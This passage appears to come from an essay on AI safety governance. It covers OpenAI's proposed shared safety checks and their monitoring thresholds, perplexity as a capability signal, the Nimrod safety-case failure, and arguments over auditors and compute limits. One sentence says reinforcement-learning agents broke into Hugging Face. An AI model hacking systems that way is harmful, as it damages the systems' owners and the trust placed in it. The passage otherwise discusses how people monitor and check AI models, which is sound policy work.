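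The effect of these checks then depends on where the thresholds are and what counts as passing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI (2026)*, a summary of the plan, says OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but leaves the threshold and the pass mark open. If monitors catch 95% of the misbehaviour that testers plant, the model passes with a mark of 90% and fails with a mark of 99%, so the proposal isn't a rule until that number is set. In a commentary on OpenAI's post, Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

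OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to tell when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity gives a smooth measure of progress, and labs already track it.

A model's score at predicting text would be a poor measure of danger by itself. The score depends on which text the model has to predict and how the lab divides that text into pieces, so companies would need a common test that none of their models had seen in training. More seriously, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning produced the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The "other tests" would therefore have to detect much of the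 danger.

A voluntary agreement also covers only the labs that join, so a company that stays out can go past the threshold while the others wait. Members may suspect one another of cheating. Outside inspectors would help, as would a law that applied to every company. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development soon, and worries that they will pick a flawed method because nobody has worked out a good one.

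### A finished safety case can be wrong

All these arrangements rest on the assumption that better evidence leads to better decisions. The Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan had a signed safety case, but Haddon-Cave's 2009 report found that the case had missed the key dangers and that a careful one would probably have prevented the deaths.

The inquiry put much of the blame on the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years. The people preparing its safety case treated their work as documenting this. Each of the three layers of review relied on the others. The officials responsible accepted the manufacturer's assurances, and the independent adviser that was supposed to check the work approved it without reading it properly.

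The aircraft was also already in service, so a bad result would have meant grounding a fleet that the armed forces were using. An AI lab is in a similar position if it writes its safety case after it has trained a model, announced a release date and promised it to customers.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft. He wanted to call them "risk cases" so that writers would look for danger instead of reassurance. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases. They also object to AI researchers reviving the idea as an addition to safety cases, because its inventors meant it as a replacement. The name may matter less than who looks for the danger. OpenAI's dissenting report serves the same purpose by giving one person the job of finding what is wrong.

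Feakins and colleagues call a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety", and think current AI work could easily slip into it. They use this idea to answer Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who argues that safety cases have bad effects on people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so he is objecting to bad safety cases.

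Bowen and colleagues wrote that a 1997 British military standard requires developers to make only one compelling safety case, after which they can stop testing. Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading, because the Ministry of Defence expects engineers to keep reassessing a system until it goes out of service.

They are right about what the rules intend, but the Nimrod's safety case was prepared for the same ministry and still became an exercise in reassurance. Greenblatt worries about what people do when they have to produce a persuasive document, and a better definition doesn't remove the pressure to persuade. Buhl and colleagues designed their version to inform deployment decisions, which is when that pressure is greatest. Starting the case before training, as OpenAI's guidelines propose, would make it more likely to change something.

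Another question is how much risk is acceptable. British safety law generally requires operators to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues point out that this is hard to apply to AI. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs any cost, and no lab could ever deploy anything. They think the British test can avoid this result because it requires only what is reasonably practicable. But at present the lab judges what is reasonable, while much of the risk falls on other people.

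Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a more basic objection to requiring a company to halt development if it can't convince outside auditors that a model is safe. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have to rely on judgement. Commercial pressure would push them towards approval, and dangerous work would continue with official backing.

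Westover also thinks the system would act too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver expects. And blocking a dangerous release doesn't stop a company's research methods from leaking to someone less careful.

One answer is that a real hold point would stop a lab that can't make its safety case, as it should, because the lab has the burden of proof. Westover replies that the auditors would probably give in, and the Nimrod example offers some support for his view. His colleague Lifland still thinks the government should be able to block training and releases. He expects its decisions to be contested, but prefers that to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work.

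The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies can spend on AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a safety argument, and a limit would take effect before anyone built a dangerous system. But a company under such a limit could still release an unsafe model, so somebody would have to decide whether each model was safe enough to use, with whatever evidence was available.
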